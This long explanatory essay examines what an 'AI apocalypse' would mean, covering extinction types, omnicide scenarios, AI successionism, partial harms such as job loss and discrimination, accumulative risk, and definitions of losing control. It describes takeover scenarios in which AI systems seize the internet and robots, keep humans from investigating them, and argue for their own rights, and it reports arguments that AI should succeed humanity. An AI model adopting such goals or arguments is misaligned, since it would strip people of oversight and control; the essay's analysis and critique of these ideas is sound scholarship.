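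A species can also be doomed long before its last member dies. Torres cites estimates of the smallest human population with enough genetic diversity to persist, which range from 150 to 40,000 people. The reserve in Aldiss's *Neanderthal Planet* holds 19,940 people, so humans in the story may be able to survive as a species or may be slowly dying out, depending on which estimate is right.

In an earlier essay, *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), Torres distinguishes at least six types of extinction and explains three of them:

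- *Terminal extinction*: *Homo sapiens* disappears forever.
- *Final extinction*: *Homo sapiens* disappears forever and leaves no successor.
- *Normative extinction*: humans have successors, but the successors lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Both outcomes in the table in which humans die out are terminal extinctions, but only the virus causes a final one. If the paper-clip maximiser killed everyone, the extinction would not be final, because the machine itself would be our successor. Most people would also call it a normative extinction, since a successor that only makes paper clips lacks nearly everything they value.

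These distinctions matter because some writers define "humanity" so broadly that AI systems could belong to it. Torres quotes Nick Bostrom's definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include a superintelligence built on Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. If a machine that counted as such a descendant killed all *Homo sapiens*, "human extinction" in their sense wouldn't have happened. Torres says the killing would then be more like genocide than like the murder of everyone.

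Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that two people can therefore both say they want to prevent human extinction, while one wants to preserve our species and the other would be happy to see a better one replace it. In the 2023 essay, Torres makes the stronger claim that in the worldview behind many public warnings about extinction, only final and normative extinction matter. That is much harder to show, because a person can hope for digital descendants and also be horrified by the thought of a machine killing eight billion people. Nobody can tell from a signature on a one-sentence statement which of these moved them to sign.

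### The killing of almost everyone

Critch and Tsimerman write about omnicide, an event that kills all or almost all humans. They leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. They apologise in case this omission is a moral failing.

Omnicide and extinction can happen together, but either can happen without the other. A war that killed 99.9% of people would be an omnicide but not an extinction, because about eight million people would be left. If people stopped having children, the species would go extinct without an omnicide.

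Critch and Tsimerman sort omnicides into five categories, according to who, if anyone, intended to kill:

1. Nobody, as in the story about the solar panels.
2. States. Armies hand their borders over to drone fleets with fixed rules for retaliation, and one violation sets off a chain of counterattacks that nobody manages to stop.
3. Institutions. Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one company releases a pathogen, hoping to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip.
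4. Individuals. People who want humanity dead rehearse the attack in a simulated world until the plan works.
5. AI systems. Two of them seize the internet and many of the world's robots, win a war with the help of human allies, and later use the remaining humans as building material and fuel.

Every omnicide fits at least one of these categories, and if it fits several, the first one listed applies. For the last four, intending to kill only some people is enough if nearly everyone dies as a result.

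The list doesn't show whether AI replaces humans, because the person or system that starts the killing may not be the one that remains afterward. The robotics companies' machines can already mine and build more of themselves, so they might keep operating after the pathogen. The terrorists' attack might leave nothing behind. In the AI story, humans are replaced before they are killed. The survivors of the war live pleasant, entertaining lives, but they no longer have the power to investigate what the machines are doing, so they don't notice that the machines are building an economy that doesn't need humans.

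### Becoming machines, or having machine heirs

Replacement could also happen slowly and without violence. According to a review of one of his books in The Futurist (1999), Moravec expects that technology will be able to replace every human part, down to the neurons, with something better. Some people would then choose to leave the human body behind.

Suppose a woman gets an artificial memory implant at seventy, and over the next forty years surgeons replace the rest of her brain and body with artificial parts, a few cells at a time. She never notices a gap, and she keeps her job, her vote, and her likes and dislikes. If everyone did the same, *Homo sapiens* would disappear without anyone dying.

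Whether AI would have replaced humans depends on whether the woman is still the same person after the operations. If she is, the people who had influence before the operations still have it, and humans are just made of a different material. If the surgeons slowly destroyed her and built something with her memories, then machines have taken over from people who are now dead. Asking her wouldn't help, because she would say she was the same person in both cases. The question is harder to ignore when a mind is copied into a computer, because the original could survive, and the original and the copy might vote differently.

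Machine heirs could also replace humans. People could build AI systems, raise or train them, and have fewer and fewer children until nobody was left. Moravec calls such machines the "children of our minds", and says they will "grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values". In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he compares the development of machines with evolution. He says ordinary industrial machinery is as flexible as a single-celled organism and the best robots of the time are like simple invertebrates, and he predicts that reptile-like and mammal-like machines will follow.

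These heirs would have no biology, so they could count as human only by some other test. Bostrom's definition requires only intelligence and an origin on Earth, so even a paper-clip maximiser would meet it. Greaves and MacAskill's stricter test requires moral status, which a machine that feels nothing might lack. Moravec's description suggests a third test, whether the heirs carry on our skills and values. But humans have never agreed on their values, and an AI system could faithfully carry on some of the worst ones.

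In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the computer scientist Richard Sutton said that we can see AI systems as our offspring and be proud of them, or decide that they aren't us and be horrified. "It's our choice", he said, though he found it odd that such a strong feeling could be a choice.

Patel replied that calling them family wouldn't settle much. The Nazis were human, and if we expected the next generation to be Nazis, we would worry a great deal about giving them power. Conversely, if visitors from another planet were wise and kind and left us alone, their origin would seem a poor reason to fear them.

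Calling the heirs human also doesn't settle whether people have lost their influence. Everyone alive in 1850 has died and left the world to later generations, and nobody calls that an apocalypse. But those people had a say while they lived, raised the children who followed them, and were in no danger of being pushed aside all at once. Machine heirs could arrive just as gradually, or they could take over while billions of people were still alive and objecting. If the heirs count as AI, both would be an AI apocalypse by the BedeutungOnline definition, but the objections to the second are much stronger.

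### The case for a successor

Some people think that a takeover by the right kind of AI would be good. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026) calls them "AI successionists". Another name, "cheerful apocalyptics", comes from a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

In a passage that Torres quotes, Moravec himself "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity, would welcome only some successors. *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games* introduces his "Worthy Successor" series as being about "posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Steering the future is a form of influence, so for Faggella an AI apocalypse in the BedeutungOnline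 sense could be the goal, provided that the AI deserves the position. The topics of his interview with Robert Wright (2026) also include "succession scenarios to avoid".

Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that succession will happen in any case:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
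3. They won't stop at human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that either AI systems or humans augmented by AI will inevitably succeed us.

Sutton's argument depends mostly on its fourth step. The most intelligent person in a country rarely runs it, which is evidence against that step. But the differences in intelligence between people are small, and where the difference is large, as between humans and chimpanzees, the more intelligent species did end up with the power. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because "augmented humans" could include the woman with the replaced brain, and if she is still the same person, humans would keep their influence.

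The four steps don't show that succession would be good, and Sutton accepts that it could turn out well or badly. He has separate reasons for optimism. He sees the universe as passing through great stages, from dust to stars, planets, life, and finally things that intelligent beings design. In his view, humans and other animals copy themselves without understanding how they work, but people will understand the minds they design and be able to change them. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton calls AI the next big step in this development, to be embraced "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In an earlier talk, quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he acknowledged that the machines might "displace us from existence" but still thought people shouldn't resist.

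There is also a moral argument for replacement that doesn't depend on cosmic history. According to Torres's 2023 essay, the philosopher Derek Shiller argues in a paper that we have a strong reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. Artificial creatures might have much better lives than ours, so replacing our species could be one way to do this. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* adds that digital minds might benefit far more from the same resources than people would, which could give them a stronger moral claim to those resources.

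One explanation for the appeal of these views is psychological. According to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, people who build AI feel a conflict between their work and its dangers, and they look for a story in which they are the heroes and the future will be good. Successionism is one such story. This may explain why some people believe it, but it doesn't affect whether Shiller's argument is sound.

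### Consent

Most people alive today haven't agreed to be replaced, and nobody has asked them. Near the end of his interview with Patel, Sutton said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, and called this a very important point.

The idea of voluntary succession fits badly with the rest of Sutton's argument. If nobody speaks for humanity, as he claims in his first step, nobody can consent on its behalf. And if succession is inevitable, it will happen whether or not people agree. Sutton could answer that each person might choose individually whether to merge with machines or retire from running things. But those who refused would still live in a world that AI systems ran.

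He also told Patel that most people already have little influence, since they have no say over who controls the atom bombs and not much over their own governments. That is true of most individuals, but together they can still vote a government out or overthrow it. If AI systems held the power, even that might be impossible.

Torres's 2025 paper on superintelligence shows how much consent can matter to the ethics of extinction. Torres holds, with some qualifications, what they call an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only because of what happens to people on the way, such as suffering and early death. If a superintelligence used honest and sound arguments to convince everyone to stop having children, and the species died out over 120 years, nothing about this would be bad on the equivalence view. On a "further-loss" view, it could still be terrible, because there would be no more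 people, no more music and no one to finish what earlier generations began.

An equivalence theorist could therefore accept a fully voluntary succession, but people's agreement wouldn't be enough to show that it was voluntary. A machine that can convince eight billion people of a true claim could probably also convince them of a false one, and the people who agreed wouldn't be able to tell whether the claim was true.

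### Would anyone be there?

Another reply is that the successors might not be conscious. Torres asks us to imagine a world exactly like ours, in which people play music, do experiments and cheer for their teams, except that they have no experiences. If value requires experience, that world would have no value, and neither would a galaxy full of unconscious machines, however clever they were.

Some supporters of succession accept this condition. Faggella named his interview with Martin Rees, the British cosmologist, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

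We might have to decide whether to step aside for machines without knowing whether they are conscious, and if they felt nothing, nobody would be left to notice the mistake. People usually judge whether others are conscious by how they behave and what they report, but an AI system learns to talk from human writing, which is full of reports of experience. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the robots win legal rights partly because people train or ask many of them to argue fervently that they are sentient. A machine's claim to be conscious would then be very weak evidence that it is.

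Consciousness wouldn't be enough by itself, either. A successor could be conscious and miserable, or conscious and cruel.

### Preferring our own kind

Some opponents of succession would object even to happy, conscious successors. *Why I am not a successionist* concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that only biological humans could satisfy. Its author opposes succession because they prefer their own kind, much as they prefer their family to random people with similar traits.

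Successionists can reply that people have defended racism in almost the same words. Preferring your own group is a bad excuse for harming another one. But most people think partiality is fine within limits. You may spend your savings on your daughter's education even if a stranger's child would learn more, but you may not steal the stranger's savings to pay for it.

A couple who decide not to have a child don't wrong the child they might have had, even if it would have been very happy. Our successors don't exist yet either, so people who decide not to build them take nothing away from anyone. Shiller's argument depends on the stronger claim that we ought to create better lives even if that means giving up our own species' future, and many people who care a lot about making existing lives better don't accept that.

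If the machines already existed and could suffer, partiality toward humans would justify much less. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. If they are conscious, he has a point. People could then owe them fair treatment and perhaps a share of the planet, but it wouldn't follow that people owed them all of it.

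## How does it differ from job loss, discrimination and other partial harms?

AI can do a lot of damage without replacing humanity. It can leave a graduate without a first job, flag an honest family as fraudsters, or persuade a lonely man that his neighbours are spying on him. These harms are partial because they affect only some people or some areas of life, and humanity can still notice them and change course, which it could no longer do in an AI apocalypse.

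### Four tests

Four questions help to tell a partial harm from a loss of human influence over Earth:

1. How many people does it reach?
2. How many areas of life does it affect?
3. Do humans still make the decisions that matter?
4. Can humans reverse it?

These tests combine points that several writers make separately, and they aren't an established scale. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) reports that researchers usually separate existential risks from social ones by how widely the harm spreads and whether people can recover from it, which supports the tests of reach and reversibility. The test about areas of life draws on the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), where people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state together. The test about decisions comes from Bales's idea of disenfranchisement.

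Humans lose their influence over Earth to AI only if AI makes the important decisions nearly everywhere and people can't regain control of them. A harm can therefore affect many people and many areas of life without causing this loss. A pandemic can reach nearly everyone and disrupt work, school and travel all at once, but human governments still decide what to do about it. An AI system that ran a single village and that nobody could remove would take a great deal of influence from the villagers but hardly any from humanity.

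Reversing a harm here means undoing it by human effort, such as a law, a lawsuit or a strike. If people could only wait and hope for the machines to change course, they would have lost their influence, even if the machines eventually did so.

### Job loss

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs is a Stanford University study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. It finds no widespread job losses. But employment of 22–25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

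The 19% compares two groups, so it doesn't mean that one young worker in five was fired. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that between November 2022 and June 2026 young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed jobs and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. If both groups had started at 100, they would now be at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Most of the gap seems to come from employers hiring fewer young people.

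Whether AI caused the gap is still disputed. According to Fortune (2026), critics objected as soon as the first version came out in August 2025. One rival explanation is that high interest rates made companies hire less. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer jobs. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, rather than those where AI mostly complements the worker.

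However, the gap shrinks once Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. They therefore call their results descriptive and say they can't yet determine the cause. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) mentions other studies that found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and the UK.

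*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to employment at their firm over the past three years, and the executives expected on average that it would cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. These findings don't contradict the Stanford figures, because a firm that hires two graduates instead of three barely changes its total workforce.

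AI use is spreading quickly. The share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of US Census Bureau data by the consultancy Kent Applied. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) gives an average of 40.7% over the latest six surveys for firms with at least 250 employees. Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable, because that month the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new figures count any firm that uses AI, whether for half its work or only for a newsletter.

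By the four tests, this is a partial harm. So far, the gap shows up among young workers in certain jobs. It mainly affects their careers, though a bad start can also harm other parts of their lives. Human managers decide whom to hire, and governments could subsidise apprenticeships or tax automation.

Even if this trend continued until no employer anywhere wanted a human, as in Moravec's plan to retire the entire human race, unemployment alone wouldn't end human influence. Pensioners have no jobs, but politicians are wary of upsetting them. Many English landowners of the eighteenth century did little work but ran the country through their property, their votes and their seats in Parliament. Enslaved people on Caribbean plantations did nearly all the work there but had no legal say in how the plantations or colonies were run.

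People without jobs could keep their influence by owning shares in the machines and voting in elections. They would also need officials and courts that carry out the government's decisions, since a vote to tax a company has little effect if nobody can make the company pay.

Mass unemployment could weaken people's votes, because a government that no longer needs their work or taxes has less reason to listen to them. But they would then lose influence because of what happened to their property and institutions after the jobs had gone. If people kept their property and their institutions still worked, humans could still run a world without jobs.

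### Discrimination

When an AI system discriminates, it usually moves burdens from some people to others. If a hiring program gives women lower scores, men get more of the jobs. That is unjust, but it doesn't reduce the influence of humans as a group.

In the 2010s, the Dutch tax office used a self-learning program to score childcare benefit claims by risk of error or fraud. Lacking Dutch nationality raised a parent's score, and officials checked high-scoring claims more closely. The office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded money back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros from one family. The program was only part of the cause. Officials were also applying rules under which a small paperwork mistake could mean repaying the entire benefit.

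Parents, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament gradually exposed this. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000 in compensation, and in January 2021 it resigned over the affair. That December, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for processing data on nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

The test of reversibility is whether humans can still change the rules and stop the practice. The Dutch could, although the remedy came late and couldn't restore the homes and marriages people had lost. Some parents were permanently harmed, but if permanent harm to individuals were enough, every fatal accident with a self-driving car would count as a loss of human influence over Earth.

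Discrimination would come closer to a loss of human influence if it favoured machines over people. For example, AI-run banks might find AI-run companies more reliable and stop lending to anyone else. No group of humans would gain from this, and human businesses everywhere might close. It would still be a partial harm as long as a court could force the banks to lend to humans.

### Depending on a chatbot

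Some people already let AI make personal decisions for them. They ask it whether to leave a partner, what to write to their mother, and whether they are right to think the police are following them.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure how often this kind of use could go wrong. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that

- the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
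- their value judgments aren't true to their own values, or
- their actions don't fit their values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into caring less about nature than she really does. Or she might understand the facts and know what she values, but have the AI write a public comment that fails to express her view.

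The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for each of the three kinds of disempowerment.

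It mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what the user truly values or does next. Similarly, a patient relies on a doctor who could mislead them about their health but usually doesn't.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of use.

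The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or filed documents because of them. In another 0.018%, users had done something that didn't fit their values. Typically they had sent a message Claude drafted and regretted it, feeling that it wasn't really theirs.

In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, but the people giving feedback may have changed over that period.

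These figures are rough. They come from one company's assistant, and the researchers looked at each conversation in isolation, so they missed anyone who followed bad advice and never came back to complain. They also checked the model's ratings leniently, counting how many were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Over 95% were, but a program that rated everything "mild" would also be within one level whenever the human hadn't chosen "severe".

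Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment leaves out how much power a person has, so even perfect figures wouldn't measure the power of the human species. They hold that a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. The people on the reserve in *Neanderthal Planet* might understand their position and still have no influence over Earth. If a chatbot convinced a president that he was a prophet, he would be severely disempowered by this definition but would still command an army.

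Individual dependence could reduce humanity's influence if it affected enough of the people who make important decisions, like the politicians in Critch and Tsimerman's story who defer to their AI advisers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it could also do so through competition. People working with AI might produce work that doesn't reflect their own values but is faster and cheaper than the work of unaided humans. The work that matters to the economy and culture would then reflect human values less and less.

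For now, people can generally stop asking a chatbot for advice, and companies can change how it answers. People might also learn to use it more carefully. In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) proposes courses in which AI misleads students in low-stakes tasks, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ. He acknowledges that nobody has properly tested whether this works for AI.

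### Can smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

Job loss, discrimination and similar harms are each partial, but Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that they should be considered together because social harms can combine into an existential catastrophe.

She contrasts two hypotheses. On the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or causes a decline it can't recover from, such as a superintelligence turning the Earth into paper clips. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. That event may be fairly modest, since most of the damage has been done by then. Climate change builds up in a similar way, with no single car journey making a noticeable difference.

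Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other, to describe how this could happen:

1. AI systems cause local disturbances, such as a faulty risk score or a convincing fake video.
2. The disturbances spread from one part of society to others that depend on it.
3. They amplify each other, for instance when one AI system's errors become another's data.
4. Once society is fragile enough, a small shock can push it into a completely different state.

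She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income. Fake videos and documents have made public debate almost impossible, and people who know they are under surveillance keep their opinions to themselves. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on what has happened. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

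If Kasirzadeh is right, the four tests have to apply to the whole situation as well as to each harm. Reversing one harm often depends on institutions that other harms may be weakening. The Dutch parents needed journalists, members of parliament and a regulator who could establish the facts and act on them. If forged documents had filled the newspapers and members of parliament had been afraid to speak, the program could have gone on harming those families with nobody able to stop it.

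Even if job loss or discrimination could help cause an existential catastrophe, it doesn't follow that either one is such a catastrophe. Similarly, smoking causes lung cancer but isn't a cancer, and most cigarettes don't lead to one. The accumulative hypothesis is about what might cause a catastrophe, while the tests describe humanity's condition at a given time.

Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario also wouldn't be an AI apocalypse in BedeutungOnline's sense, because AI systems don't take humans' place.

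*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies the idea to jobs, arguing that a society can become polarised and unstable when prosperity is less widely shared. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies it to everyday conversations with AI, whose influence can build up through repetition. Because no single conversation looks like a crisis, people may not notice what is happening or know what to blame.

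One objection to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that humanity has recovered from the collapse of civilisations before. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how a crisis in one region can quickly become global. But her hypothesis also requires that people can't recover from such a crisis, and economies and daily life largely recovered after the pandemic.

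Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios like hers leave out how people would react and include only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. If 40% of jobs disappeared, for example, one would expect strikes, new political parties and perhaps attacks on data centres long before 2040.

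This is a good objection to the idea that the decline would be smooth, though a little unfair to Kasirzadeh. She does mention citizens resisting surveillance, but in her account governments respond with more surveillance. Resistance can fail or backfire, and Jedlička himself expects it could lead to major social conflict. His argument makes an unopposed decline less likely, but it doesn't show that the conflict would end well.

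Kasirzadeh's argument gives reason to take accumulation seriously, but it provides no way to tell whether there is a threshold or how close society is to it. She calls for simulations and monitoring to find out.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that warnings about an AI apocalypse take attention away from harms like those in the Netherlands. According to *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK's House of Lords similarly called the fears exaggerated and said they mustn't distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe. The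 article itself is more concerned that both sides of the debate overlook harm in poorer countries.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this kind of distraction happens to individual people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total:

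| Experiment | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the US |
| Study 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
| Study 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the US |

Each participant in the main groups saw five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias, and another about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

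Headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The rating of AI's ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in Study 1 and 0.12 in Study 3, though the Study 3 increase could easily have been chance once the results were corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, their concern about those harms should have fallen.

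One result did point towards distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. Study 3, which had more participants, found no significant effect, and the slight difference was in the other direction. All groups in Study 3 also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

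The experiments are fairly good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people worry less about bias or job loss, at least while they are filling in a survey. They don't show what years of such headlines would do, or how institutions respond. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, questions about political agendas, funding and regulators' attention remain open. Even if people can worry more about both kinds of harm at once, a ministry has to divide a limited number of inspectors between them.

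*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a philosophical reply to the critics. It breaks their argument into separate claims, one of which is that talk of existential risk creates hype and draws investment into AI. A simpler explanation for the investment, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT impressed people. Even if the talk did contribute, the critics would still have to show that more investment means less attention to present harms. The paper concedes that the talk could distract people if it dealt only with imaginary future systems and openly played down what existing ones do.

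If harms can accumulate as Kasirzadeh describes, the two causes compete less than they seem to. Fixing a discriminatory benefits system would also preserve people's trust in the institutions that might have to deal with something worse. Some technical work is also useful for both. She points out that methods for making AI systems' decisions understandable, which researchers developed partly to address social harms, have led to methods for studying the inner workings of advanced AI.

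But the overlap is only partial. Kasirzadeh herself recommends that many specialised bodies watch for accumulating harms, but that the most advanced AI be under central, international control. The compensation paid to the Dutch parents and a treaty on superintelligence would address separate problems, and neither would help with the other. Where the work doesn't overlap, governments have to decide how much to spend on each, and they could neglect either one.

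## Is losing control of an AI system the same as losing influence over Earth?

In laws and safety reports, "loss of control" usually means the danger that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It differs from losing influence over Earth, and either can happen without the other.

Suppose an AI program copied itself onto millions of computers and nobody could find every copy, but it used them only to look for large prime numbers. People would have permanently lost control of the program, but governments, farms and armies would carry on as before, except that their computers might run slightly slower. Conversely, if a general used an AI system to plan the kind of nuclear war described in the first section, humans would lose nearly all their influence over Earth, even though the system had done exactly what he told it to do.

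In most industries, losing control means losing control of one particular thing. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked at how other fields use the term in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from Apollo Research. For carmakers it can mean a skid, and in the nuclear industry it can mean either a runaway chain reaction or a missing piece of radioactive material. Someone was supposed to be in charge of the car or the reactor and no longer is. Nobody is in charge of Earth the way a driver is in charge of a car, so it's harder to say what people would lose if they lost influence over it.

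### Setting and getting goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues complain that writers on AI discuss losing control at length without first explaining what control is. Most of these writers mean control over the AI. Chin and colleagues think people care more about whether they can still get what they need, such as food, shelter and company. They point out that a farmer can have a great harvest and still go hungry because he can't cook.

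They define control as the ability to set goals that you could plausibly attain and then achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that you want, or a range of acceptable states. Travelling faster than light doesn't qualify because it is impossible, and winning the lottery doesn't because nobody can do it reliably. The goal also can't be something that would happen anyway, so you don't control whether the sun rises tomorrow, even if you want it to.

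Whoever sets the goal could be a person, a company, a country or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians. They need some system for achieving it, which might be a thermostat, a fleet of trucks or a government ministry. Being in control then has four requirements:

1. *Setting and resetting goals.* You can choose goals, and you can change or drop them when circumstances change.
2. *A working control loop.* You can find out what is going on, decide what to do and act on the decision, over and over again.
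3. *Enough variety of response.* You have enough strength and enough different options to deal with whatever gets in the way. A heater that copes with a mild winter but not a blizzard fails this requirement, as does a thermostat that checks the temperature once a year.
4. *Aligned sub-goals.* The people and machines you rely on pursue goals that help with yours, or at least don't get in their way.

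The third requirement comes from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, who called it the law of requisite variety. Chin and colleagues add that only the variety a system actually uses counts. For example, a powerful heater set never to go above half power is in practice a weak heater.

Control is also relative to a goal. Chin and colleagues write this as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which gives "yes" if system *s* can reliably achieve goal *g*. You are in control of *g* if *f* gives "yes" for at least one system available to you. A country can therefore be in control of feeding its people but not of its climate. Being in control of a large goal doesn't require controlling every detail. A delivery company can deliver its parcels on time without steering the trucks, and a shepherd with a dog can move the flock without directing each sheep.

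### How a country could lose control of its food

Suppose a country's goal is for every household to have enough to eat all year. Its farms, ports, supermarkets and food ministry all use AI. The country's control over the food supply could fail at any of the four requirements.

A country could lose control by becoming unable to change its goals. For example, a parliament that wants food to be as cheap as possible might sign a long contract with a company whose AI system buys grain wherever the price is lowest. Then a war makes imports risky, and voters would rather pay more for food grown at home. If parliament can't get out of the contract, or can't agree on what it wants instead, the country has lost control even though the AI system is working perfectly.

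The control loop could also break. Fake harvest reports written by AI might leave the ministry with no idea how much grain there is. Officials who have relied on AI forecasts for twenty years might not recognise a bad one. Or a cyberattack might stop the trucks even though the ministry knows what to do.

The ministry could also run out of responses. It might have enough grain in store for one failed harvest, but not for a year in which the main port also closes and fertiliser runs short. AI could leave it with fewer responses if it dismissed its experienced buyers, wrongly expecting software to replace them. AI could also add to the problems it faces, such as by creating thousands of fake orders a day.

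Finally, the sub-goals could conflict with the ministry's goal. The supermarkets' ordering systems reduce waste by keeping only two days' food on the shelves, which suits the supermarkets but would be disastrous in an emergency. Systems on the same level can also clash. One saves the railway money by running fewer trains and another saves the warehouses money by storing less, and each would be harmless without the other.

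People could go hungry in all of these cases without any AI system gaining control of the food. Chin and colleagues make this point when they argue that humans can lose control through disruption alone. Their real examples are courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals swamped with fake submissions. A swamped court makes worse decisions, but humans still make them.

A loss like this could meet half of BedeutungOnline's definition of an AI apocalypse. If AI disrupted so much of the world that humans could no longer set and achieve any important goals, they would have lost their influence over Earth, but nothing would have replaced them.

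Conversely, people could keep control of what they care about without controlling every AI system. If the ministry had a year's supply of grain, staff who could run the system by hand and several independent suppliers, a rogue purchasing program would be only a nuisance. For this reason, Chin and colleagues put more emphasis on strengthening human institutions than on what AI systems can do.

### Is this definition of control too broad?

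Chin and colleagues accept that, by their definition, a truck driver who has a heart attack has lost control, and so has an airline whose chatbot gives customers discounts against company policy. Losing control in this sense is a very old problem and doesn't require a superintelligence. To distinguish such cases from losing influence over Earth, one has to specify who has lost control and of which goals. Losing influence over Earth would mean that humanity as a whole could no longer set and achieve its most important goals.

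This raises the question of whether humanity sets goals at all. Sutton argued that nobody speaks for humanity, so he would presumably say it doesn't. Chin and colleagues answer this kind of worry with the example of mathematics. Mathematicians never met to adopt the goal of discovering mathematical truths, but anyone who watches them work can see that the field has it. By the same reasoning, one could say that humanity has the goals of surviving and feeding itself.

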